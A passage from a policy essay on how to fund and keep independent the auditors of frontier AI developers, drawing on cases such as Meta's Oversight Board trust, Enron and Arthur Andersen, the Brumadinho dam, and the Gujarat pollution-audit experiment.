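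A more basic weakness of the voluntary version is that Amazon could leave. It would provide about 40% of the money in this example, well above the suggested limit of a quarter for any single funder. If it left, the other companies would have to pay more or accept fewer audits. Amazon's large share would matter much less if it had no way to stop paying. A legal duty to pay would solve this, as it does for the US body that oversees financial auditors, which runs on a compulsory charge on listed companies and brokers. Until such a law exists, members could sign contracts for several years and pay each year's contribution in advance.

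### The trust behind Meta's Oversight Board

An endowment can protect a verifier from both its founder and its customers if the founder gives enough money at the start. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, shows that a legal promise offers only limited protection when the gift is too small to last.

In 2019 Meta put $130 million into a trust to fund its Oversight Board. Harris (2019) wrote for the company in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* that this should cover the board's costs for about six years, or almost $22 million a year. The board submits an annual budget to the trustees, and the trust pays staff and members through a separate company, so none of them work for Meta.

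The version of the trust agreement in Oversight Board (2025) makes Meta's gift irrevocable, although Meta may swap assets in the trust for others that the trustees judge to be worth the same. But apart from one clause on indemnities, the agreement doesn't require anyone to add money. Changes to the agreement also need Meta's consent, and the trust's purpose covers only the governance of content on online platforms.

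Meta did add money for several years. It committed another $150 million in 2022, according to the Oversight Board. Accounts of the next payment differ by at least $60 million. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) describes budget cuts and a single $30 million contribution that would help fund the Board through 2027. Reuters reported a commitment of at least $30 million a year for three years. Readers of the annual report can't tell which account is right.

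Sources told Platformer that Meta had cut the Oversight Board's funding significantly in 2026, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that (*Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*). In May the board's co-chair, Carozza, announced funding to keep the board running through 2028 but gave no amount (*Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). Engadget's *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that the board had received only half of the reduced 2028 money by then.

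The board had sharply criticized Meta in April 2025 for ending its US fact-checking programme and loosening rules on subjects such as immigration. Platformer's sources pointed to changed priorities and the cost of building AI infrastructure, rather than to punishment for that criticism. Either way, a board that needs new money every few years has to wonder how its next decision will affect the next payment. The AI spending that the sources cited would have increased Meta's payments into a pooled audit fund.

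The board needs case referrals and policy questions from Meta as well as money, and Platformer reports that both kinds of referral have slowed. The board also gets work from users, who sent it more than 558,000 appeals in 2024, while Meta referred only eight cases. An AI auditor usually wouldn't have that alternative, because users can't submit a company's unreleased models for inspection.

The board has also tried to work with AI companies. Tolomia, citing Engadget, reports that this would require changes to the board's legal documents and that Meta hasn't moved forward with them. A founder who wants an AI auditor to last should therefore define its purpose broadly and give up the right to veto changes; otherwise, the auditor may have money it can't spend on the most important new problem.

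The size of a permanent endowment is simple to estimate:

**Endowment needed = annual spending ÷ share of the endowment spent each year**

At a cautious withdrawal rate of 4% a year, spending $22 million annually requires an endowment of $550 million, more than four times Meta's first gift. Even if Meta had given the first $280 million all at once, it would have supported only about $11 million a year indefinitely. In practice, the trust has worked as a budget paid several years in advance. Meta could stop future payments but still couldn't take back the money already in the trust, a protection the American fact-checkers never had.

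Stiftung Warentest's €180 million endowment shows that a fund can be very useful to a verifier with other income even if it is too small to cover all of the verifier's spending, since it only has to cover the losses. An AI auditor funded entirely by an endowment would need $1.25 billion to spend $50 million a year. Some AI founders and investors could afford to give that much, but probably in shares of AI companies. The trustees should sell those shares quickly. Otherwise an unfavorable verdict could reduce the auditor's wealth, and a crash in AI stocks would leave it short of money just when developers might be cutting back on safety.

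### The funding scare at the CVE catalogue

Governments can pay for verification that nobody would buy, and they can spend more than almost any foundation. For example, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) funds the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, a catalogue that gives each publicly known software flaw its own number so that a software maker, a bank and a security firm can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, the nonprofit that also tests security products, runs the catalogue. People all over the world use it, whether or not their governments contribute.

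On April 15, 2025, MITRE confirmed that its funding would end the next day. It told KrebsOnSecurity that existing CVE entries would stay online but that it would add no new ones after April 16 (KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025)). CISA, which was facing deep cuts to its own budget and staff, extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The government left the decision until the last few hours even though the $57.8 million agreement already included an option to continue until March 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* explains.

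Members of the CVE board responded by launching a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to protect the programme's stability and independence (Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025)). CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated their contract to remove the looming expiry date, and sources told Brumfield that the programme appears to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget (*CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*). In January 2026 the board learned that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to minutes quoted on longform.social.

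The catalogue survived partly because so many organizations depended on it that the threat caused an outcry within hours. A new AI auditor would have far fewer defenders. It would also make enemies, because finding a leading national AI company unsafe might threaten a government's industrial policy, which a list of software flaws rarely does. If a verifier depends on one government, can expect no useful notice of a funding cut, and would need a year to replace the money, it should hold about a year's spending in reserve.

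### Comparing the four payers

| Payer | Independence from the audited company | Stability | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | High if they pay the claims; low if the company buys the certificate and others carry the risk | Good while claims are steady; poor if insurers can exclude AI | Large for everyday failures, small for catastrophes |
| Levy | High against one company, weaker against the industry together | Good if the law requires payment; fragile if members can leave | About $250 million a year from three companies at 0.05% |
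| Endowment | Very high once the founder has given up the money and any vetoes | Permanent if large enough, otherwise a few years at a time | $1.25 billion needed for $50 million a year |
| Government | High against companies, low against the government of the day | Depends on budgets and elections | Potentially the largest |

A compulsory levy on developers looks like the best main source of funding for frontier AI audits, because developers create the risk and already spend so much that the charge would be tiny by comparison. Neither insurers nor governments are likely to fund all of the audits, but insurers can pay for tests of deployed agents, whose failures could lead to claims, and governments are better placed to fund work that uses classified information about weapons.

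A levy's main weakness is that funding can lapse when politicians delay a renewal or companies challenge the charge in court. An endowment can cover that gap without being large enough to fund the auditor permanently. If the three companies in the example paid 0.05% for one year and the auditor spent $50 million of it, the remaining $200 million would cover four more years at the same level of spending. The rate could then fall to 0.01%, and the audits could continue even if a budget vote came late.

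## Keeping auditors independent once the fee is settled

Under a levy or an endowment, the audited company no longer controls the audit fee. But it can still offer the auditor consulting contracts, jobs and a friendly place to work, and it still holds most of the evidence the auditor needs.

### Five other routes to capture

Selling advice is the easiest conflict of interest to spot. An auditor that helps a developer write its safety policy and then audits that policy is checking its own work, and it may earn more from the advice than from the audit. Outsiders can check for this if the auditor publishes what each client pays for each service. An unusually cheap audit is a warning sign, because the auditor may be using it to win consulting work.

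An auditor may also fear losing next year's audit, even when a fund pays, if the company has a say in who gets the job. A warning sign is that companies tend to replace strict auditors after unfavorable verdicts and keep lenient ones, because the remaining auditors will notice the pattern.

Individual auditors may hope to work for the company one day, which gives them a reason to impress its managers. Public career histories show how many former auditors a company has hired and how soon after their last audit, but not which auditors it is interviewing now.

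Auditors grow friendlier with the people they audit over time, and they tend to give people they like the benefit of the doubt. Signs visible to outsiders may include the same names on every report and the same few topics among the findings. If a new team then finds problems that have existed for years, the old team had probably stopped looking for them.

A company's influence over an audit is hardest to see when the auditors rely on the company for information, because this can mislead even an honest auditor. A company that chooses the documents and the interviewees has a lot of control over the verdict. A good report lists what the auditors asked for, what they received and what they checked for themselves. Without such a list, readers should assume that the company chose what the auditors saw.

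### Arthur Andersen and Enron

All five routes were open at Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, although Andersen said some of that other work was closely related to the audit. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work.

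Andersen's team had permanent offices in Enron's Houston headquarters. Several Enron managers, including the chief accounting officer, had worked for Andersen. Andersen's chief executive later told Congress that Enron had withheld important information about one of the partnerships it used to keep debt off its books.

In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. An internal email recorded their view that fees could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep Enron. Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and soon after the partners' decision Andersen removed him from Enron matters.

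In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by nearly $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy on December 2. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002 because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all of its 85,000 employees.

Even without the consulting fees that people often blame, Andersen would have had $25 million a year to lose from Enron. The 25% limit on a single funder suggested earlier wouldn't have caught the problem either, because Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But Enron mattered much more to the Houston office and to David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit. An AI auditor should therefore also check how much of each team's work and each lead auditor's pay depends on one company.

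### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, soon after another Andersen client, the telecoms company WorldCom, admitted to a huge accounting fraud. The Act created a public overseer for auditors and moved the job of hiring them from a company's managers to a committee of its board. It also set rules on auditors' side services, rotation and cooling-off periods.

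Auditors may no longer sell eight kinds of service to the listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. They can still sell tax advice if the board committee approves it in advance.

Although this ban is popular, the evidence for it is mixed. In 2002 Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that spent relatively more on non-audit services from their auditor. But Mark DeFond and colleagues found that fees for these services didn't make auditors less likely to warn that a client might fail.

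In 2004 William Kinney and colleagues studied companies that had to correct their accounts. They found no clear link between corrections and the fees companies paid their auditors for computer systems or internal auditing, two services the Act bans auditors from selling to companies they audit. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditor made fewer corrections, while those that paid more for unspecified other services made more. Advising a company teaches the auditor about it, which may partly offset the conflict of interest. Studies of average companies may miss rare disasters like Enron.

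The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both step aside after five years. Peter Carey and Roger Simnett found in 2006 that Australian partners who had been with a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail. In the United States, Henry Laurion, Alastair Lawrence and James Ryans reported in 2017 that companies misstated their accounts no less often after a new partner took over, but that past errors came to light more often. A new partner seems to help mainly by finding errors the previous one missed.

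The Act doesn't require companies to change accounting firms, with good reason. James Myers, Linda Myers and Thomas Omer found in 2003 that reported earnings tended to be of higher quality when the auditor had stayed longer. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent accounts were more likely during an auditor's first three years with a client, and no more likely after a long relationship. A new auditor doesn't know the business yet and has to rely more on what managers say. Troubled companies may also change auditors more often, which would make new auditors look worse than they are.

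The US Government Accountability Office said in 2003 that requiring companies to change audit firms might not be the most efficient way to protect auditors' independence. But since 2016 the European Union has generally required listed companies to do so after ten years, with some extensions.

The cooling-off rule bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance executive worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. In 2004 Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams found more aggressive accounting at companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director. In 2005 Marshall Geiger and colleagues found no such pattern among finance executives hired straight from the auditor. Whatever its effect on accounts, the rule is cleverly designed because it lets the auditor take the job but may force the company to find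 a new audit firm.

### The Brumadinho dam

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. Victims' families count 272, including two unborn children. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD, working for the mine's owner, Vale, had certified the dam as stable.

TÜV SÜD's staff appear to have known that something was wrong with the dam. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)*, the subsidiary reported drainage problems in March 2018, but its recommendations led to little action. Employees later noted that the dam didn't reach the required stability factor, which compares its strength with the load on it. They then switched to a new, faulty calculation method and certified the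 dam. TÜV SÜD denies responsibility for the disaster.

Brazilian prosecutors say Vale replaced a firm that was reluctant to certify the dam with a willing one, and that it had made several such replacements, according to Engineering News' *Vale fired inspection firm that failed to certify dam*. They also allege that Vale executives told Makoto Namba, a TÜV SÜD engineer, to sign the declaration "or risk losing the contract", the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports. Namba said in a deposition that he had felt pressured. If this is right, the main problem was fear of losing repeat work, and more technical training wouldn't have solved it because the engineers had already found the weakness.

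In the US, the SEC (2022) similarly accused Vale of manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates from 2016 onwards. Vale resolved the case in March 2023 for $55.9 million, according to NYU SEED, a database of securities cases, so the accusations never went to trial.

Courts in Brazil and Germany are still deciding who was to blame. In January 2020, state prosecutors charged 16 employees of the two companies and alleged that the companies had colluded to hide the danger (Agência Brasil, 2020). The trial did not open until February 23, 2026, according to *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026) by ECCHR, a human-rights group that supports the victims. In April, a higher court revived the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, which another court had dismissed in 2024 (Agência Brasil, 2026).

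In Munich, about 1,500 claimants want more than €600 million from TÜV SÜD. Hearings resumed on December 2, 2026, and the judges want to establish what data a German engineer had and whether he could judge the dam's stability from it (Antenne Bayern's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter*). The claimants' lawyer told Knauth (2026), in *Unfall*, that Brazilian staff had doubts, showed the engineer a presentation, and decided immediately afterwards to certify the dam. TÜV SÜD has always replied that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time. Munich prosecutors have also been investigating a German manager since 2019 but haven't decided whether to charge him. They have until January 2029, according to ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*.

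An engineer who refuses to sign may lose the client within weeks, while the legal consequences of signing can take most of a decade. Liability this slow does little to offset a client's threat to leave. Mine owners also have one fewer large inspector to choose from, because TÜV SÜD has stopped offering dam safety inspections (Claims Journal, 2021).

### Nearly 17,000 factory audits

Clothing and electronics brands often hire auditors to check conditions in their suppliers' factories. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits.

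*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company did them all between 2004 and 2009, looking for violations such as child labor, unpaid wages and blocked exits. Every factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory. The company assigned auditors mostly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that the strictest auditors were sent to the worst factories.

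| Difference between audits | Violations recorded (average 6.5) |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer, or 0.3 |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer, or 0.6 |
| The best-trained team member had taken one more course | About 2% more, or 0.14 |
| The longest-serving team member had more experience | More, but each extra year added less |
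| The team was all women instead of all men | 6% more, or 0.35 |
| The team was mixed instead of all men | 7% more, or nearly 0.5 |

A graduate degree made no clear difference. Unannounced visits turned up slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could have been due to chance. Factories tended to have fewer violations at each successive audit, presumably because they had fixed some problems, and the researchers adjusted for this.

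The study counts the violations that auditors recorded, and the true number is unknown. A new auditor might record trivial problems that a returning auditor sensibly ignores. But the pattern is close to what we would expect if familiarity and money both make auditors more lenient, with money having about twice the effect.

The results also suggest that rotating in a beginner would probably make an audit worse. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, a team whose longest-serving member has one year of experience records about 17% fewer violations than one whose longest-serving member has five. That is about four times the effect of having a familiar auditor on the team. Two extra training courses would roughly make up for that familiarity.

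Managers at auditing firms told the researchers that sending the same auditor back to a factory saves time and money because the auditor already knows the place. Few clients tried to influence who would be on the team, although they could have. An AI audit fund could ask for the proposed team's names and experience before signing a contract, at almost no cost.

### Remedies when few people are qualified

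The table lists the main remedies from strongest to weakest, judged by how much of the temptation each one removes.

| Remedy | What it does | Cost in a small field |
|---|---|---|
| Change the audit organization every few years | Ends the hope of keeping a client forever and breaks up friendships | Very high: needs several qualified organizations, and each newcomer starts with little knowledge |
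| Ban side services to audited companies | Removes consulting income | Lost revenue, but no lost specialists |
| Require a waiting period before job moves | Makes a quick job offer less tempting | Some specialists sit idle or avoid auditing |
| Rotate the lead auditor | Brings in someone with fewer loyalties | At least two people must be able to lead each audit |
| Appoint an internal reviewer whom the client can't remove | Protects staff who object | Part of one senior person's time |
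| Publish all ties and all refused requests for information | Lets outsiders judge the risk | A few days of work per audit |

Requiring companies to change auditing organizations is the strongest remedy but a bad choice for AI at the moment. If an auditor's first three years with a company are its weakest, as the fraud study suggests, a five-year limit would put 60% of annual audits in that period. A six-year limit, which California sets for firms that verify companies' greenhouse gas emissions, would lower the share to 50%. A ten-year limit would lower it to 30%, but AI changes so fast that a limit that long would hardly constrain anyone.

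A side-service ban is much cheaper, and a new AI auditor can adopt one before it has any consulting income to give up. The line between auditing and consulting isn't always obvious, because a useful audit identifies what is wrong with the developer's system. A workable rule is that the auditor may describe a weakness in as much detail as it likes but may not accept money to fix it. The rule will be harder for large consultancies such as Accenture, which earn most of their money from advice.

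Rotating the lead auditor works best when a deputy spends a year on the audit before taking over, because the team keeps most of its knowledge and the new lead starts with some experience. By then the deputy may be friendly with the company's staff, so the auditor's internal reviewer should come from outside the team. Enron's auditor, Andersen, had such a reviewer, Carl Bass, but Enron got him reassigned. The auditor's own board should therefore have to approve any change of reviewer during an audit.

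Waiting periods can be expensive. If three specialists who each earn $400,000 leave an auditor every year for AI developers, paying them half their salary during a 12-month wait would cost $600,000 a year. They are also hard to enforce in California, where several leading developers are based, because state law voids most agreements that stop people from taking a job elsewhere. An accreditation body could copy Sarbanes-Oxley and put the burden on the developer, which would have to find another auditor if it hired a member of its audit team within a year.

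None of these rules gives the auditor better information, so the audit contract should also let the auditor pick its own samples and interviewees and publish a list of the requests the company refused.

### Former AI company staff as auditors

People who have worked at an AI developer know which test results the company tends to leave out of its reports and which employees will give a straight answer. They may also have friends there, own shares in the company, or hope to go back. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would therefore also apply to people moving from companies to auditors. Such a rule would have applied to some of the field's leaders, including Miles Brundage and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who both used to work at OpenAI.

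A complete ban would deal with the conflicts, but it would exclude many of the people who can do the work. Suppose 100 people are able to lead a frontier AI audit, and 60 of them left AI developers in the past two years, ten from each of six companies. A two-year ban on all former AI company staff would leave 40 people. A two-year ban on auditing one's own former employer would leave 90 for each audit and still exclude those with the most obvious ties.

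Under the narrower rule, an auditor who recently left one developer might be too hard on a rival or pass on its secrets. The rival should be able to object to a particular auditor, but someone else has to decide whether the objection is fair. Otherwise companies could use objections to get rid of strict auditors, as Vale allegedly did with its dam inspectors.

Some ties to a former employer last long after a person leaves. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those agreements. Auditors should have to show that no such promise binds them, and they should sell any shares in the companies they audit. Shares in a private AI company can be hard to sell, so a former employee who still holds them should not audit that company, however long ago they left.

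## Choosing the auditor and rechecking its work

The rules in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, included several of these safeguards, but the audits were still useless. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered outside pollution audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, audit teams had to requalify every two years, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But each factory picked and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone rechecked the readings.

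Factories paid about 24,000 rupees, or roughly $480, for an audit. But visiting a typical textile plant three times a year, taking the samples and having a laboratory analyze them cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants of the relevant type around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one.

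Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the readings showed. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these backchecks but not where the next one would be. In the second year, their pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

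Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants that were still under the old system, without telling the auditors. This showed how honest ordinary audits were.

| Pollution readings | Plant hired its own auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
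| False passes (the difference) | 29 points | 5 points |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |

The new system reduced false passes by about 80%. Under the old one, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne dust, while the backchecks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' dust readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. Auditors in the new system still reported too many readings in this range.

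Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. When the researchers assigned these firms to a plant, the readings they reported were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pass than when the plant hired them. The improvement therefore can't have come only from better firms joining the new system.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the researchers' own network, reports this as a 28% reduction. The pollution estimate is less reliable than the one for false passes. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate almost in half.

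The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Accurate audits changed what plants did only where the truth could lead to a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in less than 10% when a plant exceeded it by less than half.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the new system was subject to all the parts. The best evidence comes from the bonuses, which started a year later than the rest. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, which suggests that they made auditors more accurate, although something else could have changed at the same time.

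The parts of the experiment probably depend on each other. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take higher pay without doing better work. Backchecks would achieve less if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would keep attracting customers. The experiment didn't test whether an industry will keep paying into a common fund, since the researchers raised the money themselves.

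### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and backchecks in 2012, but the High Court, which had ordered the original audits, had to agree to any change. The reform took effect only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants across the state, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can choose who audits whom.

The backchecks had not started by 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Officials reviewed the audit reports in the office but sent nobody to repeat the readings. 3ie, a research funder that had supported the experiment, suggests that shortages of money and staff or the influence of existing auditors may explain this, but no official gave a reason.

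CAG of India's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by the national government auditor, later found serious problems in audits of 26 Gujarat plants from 2017 to 2019. Only six audit reports estimated the total quantity of air pollution, and five of those estimates were wrong. Some readings didn't match those from the regulator's own inspections or the monitors installed at the plants. The regulator hadn't asked the auditors about the missing figures, and the public couldn't see the reports.

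The review shows that random assignment doesn't guarantee competent audits, and that a regulator can adopt the cheap part of a reform without the rechecking. It doesn't show that false passes returned to their old level, because the plants it covered included power stations and refineries, while the experiment covered mostly textile factories. The regulator was also short of staff. The state had abolished 223 of its posts in 2018, leaving 505.

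Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered Gujarat's system but didn't adopt it. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines and let auditors take on work assigned by the company they audit. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports experts' doubts about whether the auditors and the agency supervising them will be independent.

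### The Franken amendment

The United States came close to assigning credit rating agencies in a similar way. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken that covered securities like the CDOs whose ratings had been heavily inflated before the financial crisis. A board under the SEC, with investors in the majority, would have chosen the agency for each new security's first rating. The issuer would still have paid, and could have bought more ratings afterwards. The board could have assigned agencies by lottery or by formula and given more work to the accurate ones, but it could not have considered the issuer's preference.

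When the House and Senate merged their bills into the Dodd-Frank Act, they replaced the plan with an SEC study and let the SEC decide whether any assignment system was needed. SEC staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013. Its new rules for rating agencies in 2014 didn't include an assignment system.

Critics argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve. Supporters could reply that agencies had been competing for business from issuers, who wanted high ratings, and that the board would reward accuracy instead. That is right in principle, but defaults can take years to appear, so the board might give work to the wrong agencies for a decade.

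Critics also worried that a lottery could send a complicated security to an agency that didn't understand it. The board could have avoided this by drawing only from agencies qualified for that type of security. They feared, too, that investors would see a government-appointed agency's rating as officially approved, just when Congress wanted them to rely less on ratings. The board would have chosen the agency, not the grade, but investors might well have missed the distinction.

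The SEC also had a less drastic alternative. Under a 2009 rule, an issuer that hires one agency to rate such a security must give other agencies access to the same information, so that they can publish their own ratings. Agencies have rarely done this, because an unsolicited rating costs money to produce and nobody has to pay for it, which is also the problem with reader-pays. A second checker needs funding as well as access.

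The Gujarat study was published in 2013, after the SEC staff's report. It would have helped the supporters only somewhat, because nobody can recheck a ten-year credit forecast within two weeks, the way a college can recheck a dust reading.

For AI audits, the competence objection is the most serious one, because so few organizations can do the work. If five auditors are qualified to examine a developer and three have conflicts of interest, the lottery is between only two, but it still stops the developer from picking the more lenient one. The draw shouldn't happen every year, though. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it surely would with an AI developer. A pooled fund could assign each auditor for three years and pay it directly.

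### How many backchecks are enough?

Suppose an auditor would gain an amount G from a false pass, perhaps through a bribe or future consulting work. A false pass doesn't pay if:

**chance of a backcheck × chance that it catches the error × penalty > G**

If G is $50,000 and a backcheck catches 70% of false passes, the penalty has to exceed these amounts:

| Chance of a backcheck | Penalty needed |
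|---|---|
| 5% | $1.43 million |
| 20% | $357,000 |
| 50% | $143,000 |
| 100% | $71,000 |

An auditor can't lose more than it has, which limits how far large penalties can replace frequent backchecks, even though the cheapest system in theory combines very few backchecks with an enormous penalty. If a small auditor can lose at most $200,000, including the profits it would miss if it were struck off, it needs to face at least a 36% chance of a backcheck. Paying auditors somewhat more than their costs helps because it gives them more to lose.

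A fund can also reduce G. If the auditor is chosen by lottery and paid a fixed fee, the company can't reward leniency with next year's contract. The company can still offer bribes or jobs, so backchecks are still necessary, but they have a smaller incentive to offset.

Backchecks can also wrongly implicate honest auditors, because pollution varies from week to week and the two readings may differ. If a backcheck wrongly flags an honest auditor 10% of the time, honest auditors risk the penalty too, and deterrence depends on the gap between that 10% and the 70% chance of catching a cheater. With a 20% chance of a backcheck, the penalty then has to rise from $357,000 to $417,000. Harsh penalties for a single discrepancy would also drive honest auditors away. Gujarat's bonus formula was gentler because it averaged many readings and adjusted pay by at most 17,500 rupees per audit.

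Backchecks are also less likely to catch an auditor who does few audits. If each audit has a 20% chance of a backcheck, and a backcheck has a 70% chance of detecting a false pass, then each false pass has a 14% chance of discovery. A pollution auditor who files ten false passes has a 78% chance of getting caught at least once. An AI auditor who does only two audits and falsely passes both has a 26% chance.

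It therefore makes sense to recheck every AI audit, but only some of the findings in each. Suppose an audit reports 50 findings, five of them false, and a second team repeats the work behind ten chosen at random. The team has a 69% chance of picking at least one of the false findings. If only one finding is false, the chance falls to 20%. The second team should always recheck the few findings that decide the verdict, such as a test result showing that a model can't help build a weapon, and choose the rest at random.

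### The body that checks American accountants

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created after Enron, does this kind of checking permanently and on a large scale. The SEC oversees this nonprofit, appoints its board, and approves its budget. Nearly all of its money comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers. Larger companies pay more, and a company can't reduce its share by complaining about an inspection.

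The PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, mostly risky ones plus a random sample. They read the working papers to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, but they don't redo the whole audit.

Inspectors found serious gaps in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, the figures were 26% and 20%. These rates overstate how bad the average audit is, because inspectors seek out audits likely to have problems, and an audit with too little evidence may still have reached the right conclusion. The published reports name the audit firm but not its client, so an investor can't find out whether a particular company's audit had serious gaps.

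The best evidence that inspections help comes from foreign companies listed in the United States, because some countries let the PCAOB inspect these companies' auditors and others didn't. In 2016, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors who could face an inspection were more likely than those who couldn't to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Even the possibility of a backcheck seems to change how auditors work.

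Inspections only work as backchecks if the auditor doesn't know in advance which audits will be inspected. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly by hiring PCAOB staff. They then re-reviewed some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to settle SEC charges over this and cheating on internal training exams. An AI audit fund should keep its selection of backchecks secret, even from most of its own staff, and cooling-off rules should cover the people who do the backchecks.

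The levy has protected the PCAOB from the companies that pay it, but not from politicians. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. Supporters said this would save money and end duplication. Opponents feared that the SEC would lose experienced inspectors and have to renegotiate access to auditors abroad. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it broke the rules for budget bills. In July the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned after the SEC's new chairman asked her to.

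The PCAOB has been shrinking since then. Its budget was about $400 million for 2025, and it has approved $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). Its new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants to overhaul inspections (Cohn, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, 2026). In June 2026, the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August, it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

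A 12% smaller budget could still pay for good inspections, and it is too early to tell whether audits will get worse. To protect an AI audit fund from similar cuts, the law creating it could set a minimum budget and give board members fixed terms that end in different years, so one administration can't quickly replace them all.

### Why the second check should differ from the first

The colleges in Gujarat used the same equipment and methods as the auditors. This made sense because the main suspicion was that auditors were making up their numbers, and repeating the same test makes false numbers easy to spot. If the audited party can cheat on the test, though, repeating it will produce the same wrong result.

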